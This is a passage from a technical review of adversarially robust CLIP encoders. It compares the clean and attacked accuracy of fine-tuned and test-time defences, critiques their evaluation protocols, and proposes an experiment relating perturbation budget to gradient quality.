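On average across the nine datasets, ΔCLIP matches the original model's clean accuracy and is more than twice as robust as FARE4, but results vary widely between datasets. On Stanford Cars, ΔCLIP's accuracy is 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack. On EuroSAT, it is only 37.8% on clean images, compared with 61.4% for the original model, and falls to 5.0% under attack.

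But the comparison doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy. ΔCLIP uses ViT-H/14, which is larger than ViT-L/14, and was trained on different data with an extra captioning objective. Each of these differences could raise clean accuracy and mask a loss from adversarial training. Measuring that loss would require a second ViT-H/14 trained with the same data and objectives but no attacks, and Wang and colleagues report no such model.

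ΔCLIP also took far more compute to train. It processed about 5.8 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE, and ran for about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

### Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

Another group of methods keeps CLIP's weights and corrects its answers when someone uses it. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, introduced one called COLA, which classifies a picture as follows:

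1. Ask a language model for descriptions of each class, so that each class has 50 texts.
2. Find the 256 directions in the embedding space along which these texts vary most.
3. Make four altered copies of the picture, embed all five versions, and discard the part of each embedding that lies outside those directions.
4. Choose the class whose 50 texts best match the five versions as a group.

On nine datasets with ViT-B/32, COLA raised clean accuracy from 59.5% to 62.0%. Its accuracy on attacked pictures was 46.2% at 1/255 and about 25% at 4/255. The gain on clean pictures may come from the extra descriptions and copies, which can help classification even without an attack.

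*ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) reported a similarly small drop in clean accuracy for its test-time defence. The defence averaged 65.4%, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP and 54.4% for FARE.

These results are not comparable with those for fine-tuned encoders, because the attacks are not designed against the defence and so are much weaker. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which the attacker perturbs pictures to fool plain CLIP and the defence then classifies those pictures. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports losing only 1.1 points of clean accuracy, likewise assumes that attackers have CLIP's weights but do not know about the defence. Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, used the gradients of the encoder being tested.

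One sign of this weakness is that COLA's accuracy on EuroSAT rises from 19.2% under attacks of 1/255 to 23.3% under attacks of 4/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget. Zhu and colleagues leave attacks designed against COLA to future research.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) describes a defence that, oddly, classifies attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones. It compares a picture's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in nearly the same direction, it treats the picture as attacked and uses that direction to correct the embedding. Across 13 datasets with attacks of 4/255, it classified 80.9% of attacked pictures correctly, but only about 60% of clean ones. On photographs of aircraft, the figures were 50.0% and 19.7%.

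True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. Here the attack must have been helping the classifier, probably because the attacker uses the correct label to choose which way to push the embedding, so the direction of the push reveals the label. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, but report that it keeps some robustness against attackers who take the defence into account.

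A more basic limitation is that these methods preserve accuracy by keeping CLIP's weights unchanged, so the gradient of the ordinary CLIP score is still unrecognizable noise. One could instead follow the gradient of COLA's corrected score, which averages over altered copies much as multiview augmentation does, but Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

### Class names and captions

Zero-shot accuracy may not be the best measure of how much robust training weakens an encoder's ability to guide image generation. Gradient ascent compares images against a fixed text, whereas classification compares many texts against one image. Image retrieval, finding the right photograph for a caption, is therefore closer to the task.

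In Wang and colleagues' comparison on MS-COCO, FARE2 was better than the original CLIP ViT-L/14 at finding the photograph for a caption (38.6% against 36.5%) but worse at finding the caption for a photograph (53.6% against 56.4%). TeCoA2 was worse than the original at both tasks, scoring 32.9% and 40.3% respectively.

Cui and colleagues found the same split when they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with TRAG on CC3M, a set of captioned web images. The model's score for finding photographs rose from 33.3% to 35.8%, while its score for finding captions fell from 53.2% to 49.2%. Learning from the captions could explain TRAG's improvement but not FARE2's, since FARE2 used no captions. Neither paper explains the pattern, but it suggests that an encoder can lose several points of classification accuracy without getting worse at picking the image that fits a text.

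### What do recognizable gradients cost?

As with CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad give no zero-shot accuracy for CLIPAG, in either the paper or its supplement. They argue only that a small perturbation budget should do less harm. Cui and colleagues' results support this as long as the training method stays the same, but a small budget does not guarantee a small loss. Schlarmann and colleagues compared three ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255:

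| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA, original release | 54.6% | 50.3% (−13.8) | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.1% (−11.0) | 38.2% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 60.5% (−3.6) | 38.0% |

All three are equally robust on the 13 datasets, but they lose between 3.6 and 13.8 points of clean accuracy. At this budget, the choice of training loss affects clean accuracy far more than the presence of attacks does.

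CLIPAG uses the same architecture as these encoders and a budget of about the same size. If it behaves like them, it loses between 4 and 14 points of zero-shot accuracy. This is only a guess, because its starting weights and training data are different.

The available evidence doesn't show that training on captions puts CLIPAG near the better end of that range, though it might. When Cui and colleagues used TeCoA to train ViT-B/16 on CC3M's captioned images instead of ImageNet, average clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.9%. That average includes ImageNet, which favours the ImageNet-trained model, and CC3M was only one of CLIPAG's four sources of captions. CLIPAG also lacks the embedding penalty that helped Xing and colleagues keep clean accuracy high.

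Anyone with CLIPAG's weights could get the missing zero-shot accuracy number within a day by testing them on all the usual datasets. Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary ViT-B/32 takes ten minutes to classify the ImageNet test set on one consumer graphics card.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the perturbation budget used to train a CLIP encoder and measured both its accuracy and the quality of its gradients or pictures. Two papers tested what is probably the same encoder, the original release of TeCoA. It lost 13.8 points of accuracy in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, and its gradients added more recognizable evidence of the target than FARE's in Yang and Zhou's test. The FARE encoder trained at 1/255 lost only 3.6 points, which would make it a useful comparison, but nobody has reported how its gradients look.

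Results from ΔCLIP hint that recognizable gradients and high accuracy may be compatible. Wang and colleagues built a chatbot on ΔCLIP, trained it further on adversarial images, and then searched for perturbations that would make it output a chosen sentence. At a budget of 16/255, following the model's gradients produced images in which parts of that sentence seemed to appear as legible writing. However, these are only a few examples from a modified encoder, and legible letters are an easier test than a recognizable dog.

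A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Fine-tune the same ViT-B/32 with L∞ budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 steps in 255, using FARE's loss, TeCoA's loss and CLIPAG's caption loss. Keep the images and the number of updates the same for all three.
2. Measure clean accuracy on datasets outside the training data, leaving out PCAM, and measure image retrieval as well.
3. Show people the gradients for several texts on the same photograph, and ask them to match each gradient to its text.
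4. Generate pictures from noise for a fixed set of captions, with and without augmentation, and compute their FID.

The encoders trained with a budget of zero would show how much accuracy is lost to further training rather than to the attacks. The budgets below 1/255 matter most, because classifiers with very little robustness can have recognizable gradients. If people could match most gradients to their texts at 0.5/255, and FARE's linear trend continues down to that budget, zero-shot accuracy would fall by only about two points.

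The training would be manageable. Cui and colleagues needed about three hours to train FARE and four to train TeCoA on two consumer graphics cards, so training both at six budgets would take less than two days. Training with the caption loss would take longer if it used as much data as CLIPAG did.

Even a large loss of accuracy might not matter if the robust encoder is used only to generate images. A program can take gradients from the robust encoder and classify with the original CLIP, though it then has to store a second image encoder. The trade-off matters when the same encoder has to provide gradients and classify, for example when someone wants the gradients to explain that model's decisions.
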